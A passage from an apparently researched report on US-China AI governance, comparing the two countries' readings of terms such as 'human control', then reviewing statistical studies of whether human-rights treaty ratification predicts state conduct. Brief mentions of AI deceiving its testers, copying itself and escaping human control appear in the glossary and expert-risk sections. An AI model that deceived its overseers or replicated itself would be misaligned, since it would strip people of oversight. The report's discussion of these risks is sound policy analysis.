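The study covers only documents collected in April 2024. The team did not calculate inter-coder reliability, a measure of how often people labelling the same passage independently choose the same label. The two graders discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, so readers can't tell how many there were. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, while the executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American ones, so in places the study compares what Chinese companies wrote with what the American government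 wrote.

The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This helps answer the question here, since a ministry bears the consequences of a standard it writes for its own companies. Such a standard is therefore better evidence of intent than a summit text.

### After the executive order

The American half of the comparison relied heavily on Biden's order. Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The paper came out that June with a note that the team had finished the research before the revocation.

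Agencies had already completed most of the tasks in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. But President Trump's replacement order made American dominance in AI the goal of policy and required a review of everything done under Biden's. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

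The revocation followed an American election and was unrelated to anything China had done. It removed the text that accounted for much of the measured agreement. An executive order reflects the priorities of the president who signs it more than those of the country. Anyone who took the spring 2024 overlap as evidence of lasting American intent would have been wrong within a year.

Siddiqui and his colleagues list three American policies that did carry over from one president to the next: involvement in setting global standards, restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. Only the last has much to do with cooperation, and the first is partly an effort to compete with China. So the policies that lasted were largely about rivalry, while the language of safety changed with the president.

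Chinese texts also change. In 2024, the standard-setting committee TC260 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in its requirements for generative AI, but it removed the mention in a later draft. Officials may still have been worried, since committees cut passages for many reasons, but a comparison made a few months later would have found less overlap on one of the gravest risks.

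After Trump returned to office, Camp and Bachman found that American and Chinese policy statements differed on how large a role the United Nations should have in governing AI and which values the rules should reflect. Both disagreements predated the new administration. They matter for any shared safety principle because each side may accept the principle but reject the body that would apply it.

### What "human control" means on each side

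Experts from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have met unofficially since 2019 to discuss AI in national security. They had met 14 times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). A speaker at an event hosted by Brookings (2025) recalled that the participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, which kept them from understanding each other's views precisely.

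Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the American and Chinese teams compared definitions their governments' agencies had already published, instead of negotiating a common definition of each term, which they feared would produce a "lowest common denominator". Each team then wrote its own glossary. The two glossaries are useful because they differ, although China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, has called the result a "shared glossary".

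The two governments seem closest on "human control", a phrase Xi used at the White House in September 2026. The glossaries are unofficial, but both quote official texts on this subject.

The American text is a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, issued in its current form in 2023. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) quotes the directive's requirement that designers leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive doesn't specify when they must exercise that judgment, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A commander may therefore do all the judging before launch.

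The Chinese text is a working paper that Beijing submitted to United Nations talks on such weapons in 2022. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) describes the working paper's two classes of weapons. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control and allow a person to intervene at any time. "Unacceptable" weapons, which China would prohibit, have five features: they are lethal, operate without human involvement for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things their makers did not foresee.

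Suppose an army sends a drone behind enemy lines to destroy tanks. Jamming cuts its radio link, and the drone then picks out a tank and attacks it. The American directive could permit this, provided that the commander who launched the drone had properly judged the use of force beforehand. Under the Chinese standard, the drone is not an acceptable weapon, because nobody could intervene. But it is not clearly unacceptable either, because it attacks only tanks and does not learn. The Chinese ban will cover very few weapons if a weapon must have all five features to fall under it.

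On paper, China would set stricter requirements for the weapons it allows, but it would prohibit almost none. The American rule is less strict about timing, but the American military must follow it, whereas the Chinese paper is a negotiating position.

The experts' own definitions differ in a similar way. In the American glossary, "meaningful human control" requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the target and setting to act lawfully, and be trained properly on a tested weapon. The Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term and takes it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. The jammed drone could meet the American definition but not the Chinese one.

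The pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, covers only the one point on which the two meanings already agree. A human launched the drone, so both militaries could send out thousands like it and still keep the pledge.

The phrase leaves less room for different readings when it applies to a single act, such as an order to launch nuclear weapons, which is a specific decision by an identifiable person. Participants in the unofficial dialogue had also agreed that humans should control that decision, and Brookings noted that Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle at their meeting in Lima in November 2024. The principle still leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings on which a president would act.

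Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on transparency, but the agreement looks weaker in the glossaries. The American team defines transparency by how much information about an AI system is available to the people who deal with it. The Chinese definition also includes clear explanations, but adds that transparency must not harm "national interests". American officials keep secrets on the same grounds, though the American definition doesn't include that exception. Either government could withhold news of a dangerous AI incident and still claim to support transparency.

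The two sides continued their work on definitions at a round in Munich in February 2025, where they proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American glossary now includes "loss of control", which means that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself. The two countries' experts agree more closely on this danger than on weapons.

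### What experts fear

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) gathers public statements by scientists, officials and company leaders in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told US senators that highly autonomous systems could make catastrophic mistakes if left unchecked. The TC260 requirements also call for companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans or replicate or modify themselves.

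The two researchers searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks, starting from keywords such as the Chinese terms for "existential risk" and "alignment". They did not try to measure how common such views were, and such a search will find worried experts in almost any large country. But the statements do show that some Chinese experts worry about losing control of AI. If the leaders of both countries shared that worry, they would face an assurance problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but scientists can be worried for years before leaders are.

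Wasil and Durgin also found a large difference in what "safety" covers. The same TC260 document lists content that could incite people to overthrow the socialist system among its main risks, and tells companies to suspend users who repeatedly try to generate "illegal, unhealthy information". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Siddiqui and colleagues translate the document's title as "safety requirements", while Wasil and Durgin use "security requirements". An American official who reads that China has strict AI safety rules may think of tests for bioweapons, although many of the rules concern political speech.

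Both countries also endorse international "cooperation" on AI, but each mostly means cooperation with countries other than its rival. A bill in the US Senate told federal agencies to seek common AI standards with "like-minded countries", a phrase that would normally exclude China. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported talks on an international institution within the United Nations, where many member states are friendly to Beijing.

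### What similar wording reveals about intent

American and Chinese AI principles may be similar because both governments want the same thing, because drafters chose words vague enough to suit everyone, or because one side borrowed fashionable language from the other. Chinese companies do read American work on AI safety, and a Tencent white paper refers to American model evaluations. The similarity reveals much about intent only in the first case, and counting matching phrases can't distinguish that case from the other two.

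Shared wording, like a signature, is weak evidence of serious intent if a government without that intent would probably have agreed to it too. Almost any government would say that AI should be reliable, so agreement on reliability is almost no evidence. Comparing the texts is still useful to negotiators. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the dialogue with Brookings, told China Daily that the aim was partly "understanding why we define things differently". Understanding this can prevent a false agreement, in which both sides accept a phrase and each later accuses the other of breaking it.

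Differences may be better evidence than similarities. If a government leaves liability or disclosure out of its rules after both its rival and its own scholars have raised them, the omission is probably deliberate. An exception that a government keeps for itself while endorsing a principle is probably deliberate too. But an omission can also mean that officials have not reached the subject yet, so one that persists through several drafts is stronger evidence of a choice than one in a first draft.

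Wording is evidence of a government's intent when an insincere government would find it awkward to adopt. Such a text names a test, a threshold and an office that must act, binds the government's own companies or soldiers, and stays in force after a change of leader. Biden's order met some of these conditions, with its reporting threshold for large models, but did not outlast his term. If Washington and Beijing each required their own developers to halt a release after the same test result, that would be much stronger evidence of intent than a shared commitment to human control, because a government that cared only about winning would have little reason to slow its own companies down.

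## Cross-country statistics: whether states keep the human rights treaties they ratify

Human rights treaties are binding, so they should predict conduct if any written commitment does. The first large statistical studies found that states that had ratified them respected human rights little more than states that had not, and in some comparisons less. Researchers have since disagreed about how to measure abuse, leaving it unclear whether ratification is associated with better or worse conduct.

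### Ratifiers and other states

Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) uses ratings of 166 countries between 1960 and 1999 in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's share of seats in parliament. For torture, she scored each country from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant) based on the wording of the US State Department's annual human rights reports, starting with the reports for 1985. A country scored 4 if officials described torture there as "common" and 5 if they described it as "widespread".

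She first compared average scores for country-years (one country in one year) with and without ratification. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Treaty | What the score measures | Ratified | Not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide, from 0 to 5 | 0.074 | 0.093 |
| Convention against torture | Torture, from 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Article 21 of the same convention | Torture, from 1 to 5 | 2.06 | 2.85 |
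| Covenant on civil and political rights | Unfair trials, from 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Covenant on civil and political rights | Limits on civil liberty, from 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Inter-American torture convention | Torture, from 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 2.96 |

For every worldwide treaty, states that had ratified scored better on average than states that had not, but the gap for the torture convention was only 0.06 points. In the Americas, states that had ratified the regional torture convention scored worse than eligible states that had not. The same was true in Africa and Europe for their own torture treaties.

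Averages also don't show how many of the worst offenders had ratified the treaties. States had ratified the Genocide Convention in about half of the country-years without recorded genocide, and in 47% of the country-years in which genocide or political mass murder killed between 64,000 and 128,000 people.

Article 21 lets other members file a formal complaint about a state's use of torture, and states must accept it separately from the rest of the convention. Only 45 countries in the study had done so. The gap in torture scores between those that accepted it and those that did not is 0.79 points, thirteen times the gap for the convention itself, and acceptance falls steadily as torture gets worse. Accepting Article 21 is therefore a fairly good indicator of how a state behaves, much better than ratifying the convention, which is nearly useless as an indicator. Signalling theory predicts this,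 since a government that tortures has more to fear from a complaint.

### Allowing for other differences

Rich, peaceful democracies might ratify more treaties and torture less without either fact explaining the other. Hathaway therefore estimated each country's expected score from its wealth, population, wars, level of democracy, dependence on aid and previous year's score, and checked whether ratifiers did better or worse than that. She also counted the years since ratification, because she assumed that treaties work slowly.

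No treaty was reliably associated with better practice. Parties to the Genocide Convention had significantly worse records than expected, but only when she allowed for fixed differences between countries. Parties to the torture convention also had significantly worse records, but only when she left those differences out. She found no clear relationship for the other worldwide treaties. Because the negative results depend on how she treated country differences, they are weak evidence that ratification did harm. The findings are better evidence that ratification had no large benefit that the method could detect.

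States that had accepted Article 21 also lost their advantage once Hathaway controlled for other differences, and tortured no less than expected. So the clause may have worked mainly by screening, attracting states that already tortured less, a possibility she raised herself.

Hathaway did not conclude that treaties cause abuse. Governments with worse records may be keener to ratify, and the standard statistical correction requires a factor that affects either ratification or abuse but not both, which she had not found. Comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers could also miss a real benefit. Campaigners and foreign governments criticise torture whether or not the torturing state has ratified anything, so if a treaty strengthens the standard for everyone, both groups improve together and the comparison shows no effect.

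### Treaties as statements

Hathaway argues that a treaty both creates legal duties and lets a government tell the world where it stands. She calls the latter "position taking" and compares it to a vote that a member of Congress casts to please people rather than to change anything. Governments can't easily join a treaty without complying when others can detect and punish a breach. For example, a country that joins a trade agreement but keeps its tariffs high will soon face retaliation. A country that tortures its citizens doesn't face the same kind of retaliation, because other countries won't respond by torturing their own.

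When monitoring and enforcement are weak, a government can take any credit for joining a treaty and carry on as before. Hathaway suggests that this credit may even do harm, because critics who have won a ratification may ease their pressure for real change. This would explain why ratifiers sometimes look worse than expected, but her statistics do not test it, since she did not measure the pressure on governments. She also allows that activists may cite a public commitment for decades, so the benefit could come after her data end.

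### Six treaties and 2,058 country-years

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui narrowed the question to the most basic abuses and widened the range of treaties. They graded up to 153 states a year on a five-point scale that runs the opposite way from Hathaway's:

- 5, rare repression: the rule of law is secure, and political imprisonment and torture are rare.
- 4, limited repression: the state imprisons some people for peaceful politics, but torture is exceptional.
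- 3, widespread repression: political imprisonment is extensive, and political murder may be common.
- 2, extensive repression: murders and disappearances are common, mainly among people involved in politics.
- 1, systematic repression: terror reaches the whole population.

The main analysis covers 2,058 country-years between 1978 and 1999. It relates a state's grade to its grade the year before and to how many of the six core treaties it had ratified. It also includes the number of international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with members in the country, and the country's income, trade, population and level of democracy.

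The coefficient on treaties is −0.069. It comes from an ordered probit model, which assumes that respect for human rights varies continuously on an unobserved scale and that the five grades divide this scale into bands. A coefficient is the distance a state moves along the scale when a factor rises by one, measured in standard deviations of the model's random error. Each additional treaty therefore goes with a small shift towards repression, and all six with a shift of about 0.41.

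A government's grade from the previous year predicts how it will treat its citizens far better than its treaties do. A state that was one grade better the year before sits 1.46 higher on the hidden scale, more than three times the difference associated with all six treaties. Civil war also matters more than the treaties, and is associated with a drop of 0.91 in a version of the model that covers the years up to 1993.

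Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also converted the coefficients into probabilities. For an otherwise typical autocracy, the predicted chance of widespread repression is 28% if it has ratified none of the six treaties and 42% if it has ratified all of them. For a typical democracy, the figures are 18% and 30%. These probabilities compare country-years that are otherwise alike in the model, so they do not predict what would happen to a state that ratified all six.

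### Why the coefficient does not show harm

A government that faces a growing rebellion may start arresting its opponents and, in the same year, ratify a treaty to placate critics abroad. The model accounts for how repressive the government was the year before, but not for whether repression was already rising. The data would show ratification followed by worse repression, although the rebellion caused both. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledge that they cannot tell whether ratification gave governments cover for abuse or failed to stop abuse that was already getting worse.

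A second difficulty is that ratifications and reports of repression both increased between the 1970s and the 1990s, so they would be correlated even if they had nothing to do with each other. When the two researchers gave each year its own baseline, the treaty coefficient shrank by half, to −0.034 (standard error 0.024), and was no longer statistically significant.

That version of the model also leaves out the previous year's grade, so we can't tell which of the two changes shrank the coefficient. But another version keeps the previous grade and only separates the years after the Cold War from those before. The coefficient shrank there too, to −0.043, and was only marginally significant. Much of the original result therefore seems to come from comparing later years with earlier ones rather than from comparing ratifiers with other states at the same time.

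The result for NGOs held up better, with a coefficient that stayed positive and significant when the researchers gave each year its own baseline. Each organisation with members in a country is associated with a shift of roughly 0.0003 towards respect for rights, so a thousand of them would outweigh four treaties. The researchers take this result as support for their argument that campaigners can use a government's empty promises to put pressure on it.

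This finding deserves the same suspicion as the one about treaties, because a government that lets its citizens join a thousand international organisations is probably less repressive to begin with. The model also does not test whether NGOs achieve more in countries that have ratified, as we would expect if the treaty promise itself gave them leverage.

### Why abusive governments join

The worst abusers also ratify human rights treaties. *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* (Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, 2008) looked at the states that both the US State Department and Amnesty International regarded as extreme abusers in 2002. The table compares the share of these states that had ratified each core treaty with a rough share for all states, calculated by dividing the number of parties in 2001 by the 193 states that could have joined.

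| Treaty | Extreme abusers that had ratified, 2002 | All states, 2001 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against torture | 68% | 64% |
| Covenant on civil and political rights | 86% | 76% |
| Convention on discrimination against women | 86% | 87% |
| Covenant on economic and social rights | 91% | 75% |
| Convention on children's rights | 95% | 99% |
| Convention on racial discrimination | 100% | 81% |

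The group of extreme abusers is small, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but there is no sign that these states avoided the treaties, including the one prohibiting torture.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues offer an explanation. Governments criticized for their human rights record have the most to gain from looking respectable, and they have seen for decades that other countries do little to punish treaty violations. The remaining risk is that opponents at home can quote the treaty against them. Rulers have little reason to worry about this if they can silence those opponents, but more if they depend on a legislature, a party or an election.

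Tunisia and Malaysia illustrate the difference. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in Tunisia in 1987, set up a human rights commission and ratified the torture convention the next year. Foreign criticism subsided, and repression increased in the 1990s. Malaysia's government also used force against protesters and was criticized abroad, but it had to win elections. It ratified only two of the main treaties, those on women and children. Observers have suggested it feared that ratifying more would strengthen the opposition.

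The statistics best support this account for a small group of extremely repressive governments. Using data on 133 states from 1976 to 2002, the three researchers estimated that such a government had a 93% chance of having ratified at least one treaty if its ruler was unconstrained, and a 73% chance if the ruler faced strong constraints. Among moderately repressive states, those with constrained rulers were more likely to have ratified, which the researchers had not expected.

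For that group, an observer can learn more from reluctance to ratify than from ratification, because the rulers who hesitated were the ones for whom a promise might have had consequences. An observer should learn very little when a ruler whom nobody at home can hold to account accepts a treaty.

### Whether anyone rewards ratification

If governments ratify human rights treaties to look good, someone should think better of them for it. In *Rewards for Rights Ratification?*, Nielsen and Simmons (2012) tried to identify who. They studied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture, and the optional part of each that lets individuals complain to a United Nations committee. They compared states that had just ratified with similar states that had not, over the year of ratification and the next five years.

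Ratifiers received no more foreign aid. Officials in Norway and Germany confirmed in interviews that their governments did not tie aid to ratification. Wealthy countries did not import more from ratifiers either, and they imported about 24% less from states that had accepted the covenant's complaints procedure than from comparable states. Foreign investment did not change significantly, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large reward or penalty. Even a 39% fall after ratification of the covenant was not statistically significant.

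Nielsen and Simmons also looked for praise of states that ratified. Among 34,335 European Union press releases from 1985 to 2010, they found 16 that praised a state for joining a human rights agreement and 31 that criticised a state for violating one it had joined. They also read all 151 US State Department daily briefings that mentioned a country within the two weeks around its ratification, and none openly mentioned the ratification. The closest was a complaint that Cuba was trying to improve its image while cracking down on activists. Amnesty International did not criticise ratifiers any less.

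This is a serious problem for the idea that ratification brings legitimacy. Nielsen and Simmons point out that outsiders who watch repressive states closely can see that nothing has changed, so it is odd to claim that this scrutiny leads those states to seek respectability through treaties. They suggest that scholars should look for the reasons for ratification in domestic politics.

A defender of the legitimacy account might not fully accept this conclusion, because a government that gives up almost nothing by ratifying does not need much in return. Avoiding the embarrassment of being among the last to stay out may be enough, and that benefit would not show up as aid or a press release. But the search does rule out the stronger claim that ratifiers can generally count on visible praise. It also turned up some support for the campaigners' strategy. When European Union officials criticised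 a state for an abuse that broke a treaty it had joined, they cited the treaty.

### Stricter monitors

All these studies of abuse depend on reports by people whose methods changed over time. Suppose torture in a country falls by a third over twenty years. At the start, an embassy relies on a few newspaper stories and mentions "reports" of torture. By the end, local lawyers are documenting cases, and the embassy mentions "numerous" allegations. Under Hathaway's rules the country's score would worsen from 3 to 4, although fewer people were tortured. If the country had ratified the torture convention in between, the treaty would appear to have increased torture.

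Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui anticipated part of this problem. They chose 15 states at random and counted the words the State Department devoted to torture in each one three years before it ratified the torture convention, in the year it ratified, and three years after. They saw no systematic increase in attention as a result of ratification.

But their own figures fit a general trend towards more thorough reports. One of the 15 states had never ratified. In 11 of the other 14, the later passage was longer than the earlier one, and the median length rose from 164 words to 407. In eight of those 11 countries, the repression grade was the same at both dates, so worsening abuse does not obviously explain the extra words. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that monitoring became stricter over time, which a test for a sudden jump at ratification would miss.

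Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that this gradual tightening hid real improvements. He had proposed a correction in 2014, using a model that infers respect for human rights from many imperfect indicators. Some indicators come from the yearly reports, and the model allows the standard behind them to change. Others are records of mass killings, which scholars revise as evidence emerges, and the model holds the standard for these fixed. The fixed records can therefore be used to detect drift in the reports. On the corrected scores, respect for human rights has improved since the 1980s.

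When Fariss used the corrected scores to study treaties, the relationship between ratification and respect for human rights changed from negative to positive. He found the same result across a variety of measures and statistical models.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement came from the model's assumptions. Mass killings are rare, and the model gave them far more influence over the trend than common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. When they replaced all the data on lesser abuses with random numbers, the model produced the same improving trend. The improvement disappeared when they let every type of indicator carry similar weight.

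This result seriously weakens the corrected scores as evidence about torture in particular, since prisons may be no less brutal in a world with fewer genocides. But the objection may not settle the matter. The mass-killing data had a special role in the model because, if every indicator may drift, there is nothing left to measure the drift against.

Fariss replied in 2019 that his critics had concentrated on how academics turn reports into scores, whereas the change he was concerned with was in how monitoring organisations gather and write up the information. He used simulations and alternative ways of modelling time to defend the finding that practices had improved.

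Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park tested the two possibilities separately in 2023. They used machine learning to analyse the language of the reports and found substantial evidence that the relationship between text and score had changed over time. They also ran an experiment on the people who score the reports and found no sign that coders had become stricter. They concluded that the bias enters when organisations monitor and report abuses. This supports Fariss on where the problem lies, but it does not establish how large the correction should be or that his anchor is the right one.

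The earlier results with year baselines offer a rough cross-check. If monitors became stricter towards all countries at the same pace, giving each year its own baseline should remove most of the distortion. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui did this, the negative relationship faded, as Fariss would expect, but did not become positive. This may be because monitors tightened their standards faster for some countries than for others, which a common baseline would not correct, or because the positive relationship depends on the weight Fariss's scores give to mass killings.

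Even if Fariss is right that the correlation is positive, it does not show that treaties constrain governments, because states that are becoming less violent may also be more willing to ratify. His correction fixes the measurement of conduct but does not account for which states choose to join. AI incident counts have a similar measurement problem. Public trackers and company disclosures are likely to reveal more incidents each year, so a rising count after a summit would not show that the declaration had failed.

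### How much ratification predicts

Despite the dispute over measurement, ratification alone remains a poor guide to conduct. On Hathaway's figures, knowing that a state had ratified the torture convention should have changed an estimate of its torture score by 0.06 points. By 2002 every extreme abuser had ratified the convention on racial discrimination, so ratification could not have helped anyone identify them. Stricter monitors might have exaggerated the amount of abuse, but they are unlikely to have wrongly placed governments at the very bottom of the scale.

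Near-universal membership makes a treaty even less informative, for the reason illustrated earlier with invented numbers. It also leaves researchers with almost no non-members to compare with members. By 2001, only the United States and Somalia had not ratified the convention on children's rights. Somalia had no functioning central government to ratify it, and the United States stayed out in large part because of opposition in the Senate. Neither was a good guide to what other countries would have done without the treaty.

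That odd pair also qualifies the idea that a refusal is more informative than a signature. A refusal is informative only if it reflects what the government intends to do, and states stay out of agreements for many other reasons. The United States was absent from UNESCO's recommendation on AI because it had left the agency, so its absence is no evidence of how it meant to treat AI.

Accepting a treaty's optional clauses predicted a state's behavior better than ratifying the treaty itself. States that accepted a clause letting others file complaints against them had clearly lower levels of torture, though accepting it does not seem to have changed their behavior. No AI declaration endorsed by both the United States and China contains such a clause. If either government offered to let the other file complaints about its handling of AI incidents, with a duty to answer them, that offer would predict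 its conduct better than endorsing another list of principles.

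## Cross-country statistics: courts, legislatures and campaigners at home

A treaty can work in some countries even when the average across all countries shows little effect. If ratification cut torture by a fifth in 60 countries and changed nothing in 120 others, the average fall would be under 7%, and errors in the data could easily obscure it. After the first discouraging studies, researchers therefore began to ask who inside a country could use a treaty against the government that had ratified it.

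### How a promise abroad gains force at home

Other governments have little reason to punish a state for abusing its own citizens, who have much stronger reason to object. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, argues that ratifying a human rights treaty helps those citizens by changing the government's agenda, giving them a text to use in court and making their campaigns more likely to succeed.

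The effect on the agenda is the mildest. A cabinet might favour a ban on child soldiers in principle and never get round to it. Once a treaty on the subject exists, the cabinet has to decide whether to join, and silence starts to look like opposition. Presidents and prime ministers negotiate treaties, so they can also use one to put a reform before a legislature that might not have taken it up. These effects depend on the government already sympathising with the treaty, and Simmons expects them to change laws more than the conduct of police and prison guards.

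Courts matter more when a government is unwilling to comply. In the Netherlands a ratified treaty overrides any conflicting statute, while in many common-law countries parliament must first turn the treaty into domestic law. Either way, people who sue the government gain a text that judges must interpret. Simmons cites Israel, whose Supreme Court ruled against the use of "moderate physical pressure" in interrogations. The court left parliament free to authorise the practice, but members would have had to vote for it openly, and one critic remarked that Israel would then be the only country to legislate torture. Such rulings require judges who can rule without fear against the government, which is usually the defendant.

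Campaigners can use a treaty even where courts are weak. Simmons reasons that people join a campaign when the right is worth a lot to them and they have some chance of winning it. In a stable democracy, people already have most of the rights in the treaty, so one more is worth little. In a stable autocracy it would be worth a great deal, but the police will probably crush the campaign. The product of value and chance is therefore largest in countries that have some experience of democracy but no secure rights. Invented numbers show how this might work:

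| Type of state | Value of winning | Chance of winning | Expected value | Expected value if a treaty raises the chance by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| State in transition | 7 | 40% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Stable democracy | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If the time and danger of joining amount to 3 for each person, the treaty leads people to act only in the state in transition. The treaty can improve their chances of success because legislators who voted for it find it awkward to oppose a campaign that quotes it, and because it attracts lawyers and opponents of the government who had no previous interest in the issue. In India, for example, a national commission for women set up in 1990 used the country's 1993 ratification of the women's convention to press for specific programmes.

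In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) describes a test of whether citizens care about such commitments. In surveys between 2005 and 2011, she asked well-informed Americans and Colombians whether their government should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. A random half also read that the torture convention outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. The results suggested that people who knew of the commitment held their government to it. But this group read about both a legal ban and a ratification, so we can't tell how people would react to a declaration that no parliament had voted on.

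### Where ratification helped most

To test the theory, Simmons needed factors that affect ratification but not abuse, which Hathaway had lacked in 2002. She used the share of neighbouring states that had ratified, whether the country had a common-law legal system, and how difficult its rules made ratification. She first used these factors to predict which states would ratify and when. She then related states' conduct to the predicted ratifications rather than the actual ones, so that a government's private reasons for ratifying should not affect the result.

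Simmons (2009), in *Civil Rights in International Law*, applied this method to religious freedom, using data that classed each country as free or restrictive in each year. States that had ratified the covenant on civil and political rights were freer on average, but the difference was statistically significant only five years after ratification. In countries with some experience of democracy since the Second World War but no stable record of it, ratification was associated with an 11% rise in the average score. The score fell slightly but not significantly in stable democracies, and the estimate for stable autocracies was too imprecise to support any conclusion.

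This pattern fits the theory, as does Simmons's finding that people join more international NGOs in the four years after their country ratifies. But she describes the statistical support as weak. Her model compares each country with its own past, and legal traditions and ratification rules rarely change, so they can explain little about when a country ratifies. The test therefore depends mainly on whether neighbouring countries ratified. A wave of liberalisation across a region would both lead neighbours to ratify and improve religious freedom. Simmons controlled for the region's average level of religious freedom, and her result held.

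Neumayer (2005), in *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?*, had already found that ratification rarely had the same effect everywhere. Improvement after ratification was more likely in countries that were more democratic or whose citizens took part in more international NGOs. In very autocratic states with a weak civil society, ratification had no effect and was sometimes associated with more abuse.

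Neumayer's results suggest that the most democratic states gain most from ratification, whereas Simmons found the clearest gains in partly democratic states. The results may differ partly because of which rights were studied, since stable democracies have more room to improve on some rights than on others. Neither found that ratification reliably helps in stable autocracies, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes Chinese citizens could hold their government to an AI principle.

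### Empty signatures and unsigned compliance

Whether a government ratifies a treaty can be a misleading guide to its intentions. Simmons calls governments that ratify with little intention of complying "false positives" and governments that support a treaty's aims but stay out of it "false negatives". Burundi, Cambodia and Uzbekistan, none of them known for respecting human rights, had ratified all six core treaties by 2009 without any reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty. States with a reputation for the rule of law attached more reservations than others, probably because they expected judges to apply the text. Reservations can therefore be a sign that a government takes a treaty seriously.

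Insincere governments seem to have timed ratification to their advantage. Rulers of countries that had never been democratic tended to ratify most of the treaties late in their time in office, when their successors would bear the consequences. For several treaties, governments that controlled the press were also quicker to follow their neighbours in ratifying. Simmons compares this to camouflage, since critics can put much more pressure on one of five holdouts than on one of fifty.

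Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, attributes both kinds of error to what governments expect to happen at home after they ratify. A dictator who uses torture risks little by ratifying, as Powell and Staton also argued, while a democratic government whose police use torture has to fear that judges and legislators will act on the treaty. The states whose conduct a treaty would change most should therefore be the most reluctant to join.

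She tested this on more than 160 countries with a hazard model, which estimates how each factor affects the chance that a state which hasn't yet ratified will do so in a given year. In the least democratic states, one extra point on a torture scale from 0 to 2 was associated with about a 40% higher chance of ratifying, though this could be a fluke. In the most democratic states, it was associated with about a 30% lower chance, a statistically significant result.

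A democracy that hesitates over a demanding agreement may be taking it more seriously than an autocracy that signs at once. Hathaway points out in *The Cost of Commitment* that Afghanistan, Colombia and Mexico, which regularly practised torture, had all ratified the torture convention by the end of 1987. Belgium and Iceland, with much better records, waited until the second half of the 1990s.

### Proof, vetoes and protest

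Yonatan Lupu, a political scientist, argued in 2013 that treaties protect some rights better than others because courts can enforce only what someone can prove. A government that bans a newspaper usually leaves a written order, which the editor can take to court. Torture is harder to prove because it happens in a cell, most of the witnesses are police officers, and prosecutors have to meet a high standard of proof. Lupu found that states that joined the covenant on civil and political rights later showed more respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but did not torture or kill less.

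AI principles also differ in how easily outsiders can tell whether they are being followed. Anyone can see whether a video is labelled as AI-generated, but perhaps only a few employees will ever know if a laboratory ignores signs that its model is deceiving its testers.

Legislatures can protect a commitment by refusing to undo it. In later work, Lupu found that human rights treaties did more to reduce repression where a government faced more legislative veto players, people or parties whose consent it needs to change the law. Such a government cannot easily pass laws that get around a treaty. Simmons found that strict ratification procedures also delayed some states' entry into treaties. The same hurdles may make an agreement harder to abandon later. Leaders who announce an AI declaration do not face these hurdles at either stage.

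Vreeland found that dictators who allow several parties torture more than other dictators and are also more likely to sign the UN Convention Against Torture, so a limit on a ruler can't be assumed to be a safeguard. Opponents may be strong enough to get the ruler to sign a treaty but too weak to make the ruler comply with it.

Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter reached a more hopeful conclusion about harsh rulers in their 2019 book *Contentious Compliance*. According to Entman's (2019) summary, *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed*, they used 25 years of data from more than 140 countries to predict how much each government would repress, based on how secure its leader was, how much the leader gained from office and how strong the courts were. They then estimated what changed when a treaty was in place. Leaders with a lot to lose and weak courts were the most likely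 to repress, and treaties restrained them the most. Treaties also led to more protest, because people expected the leader to hold back.

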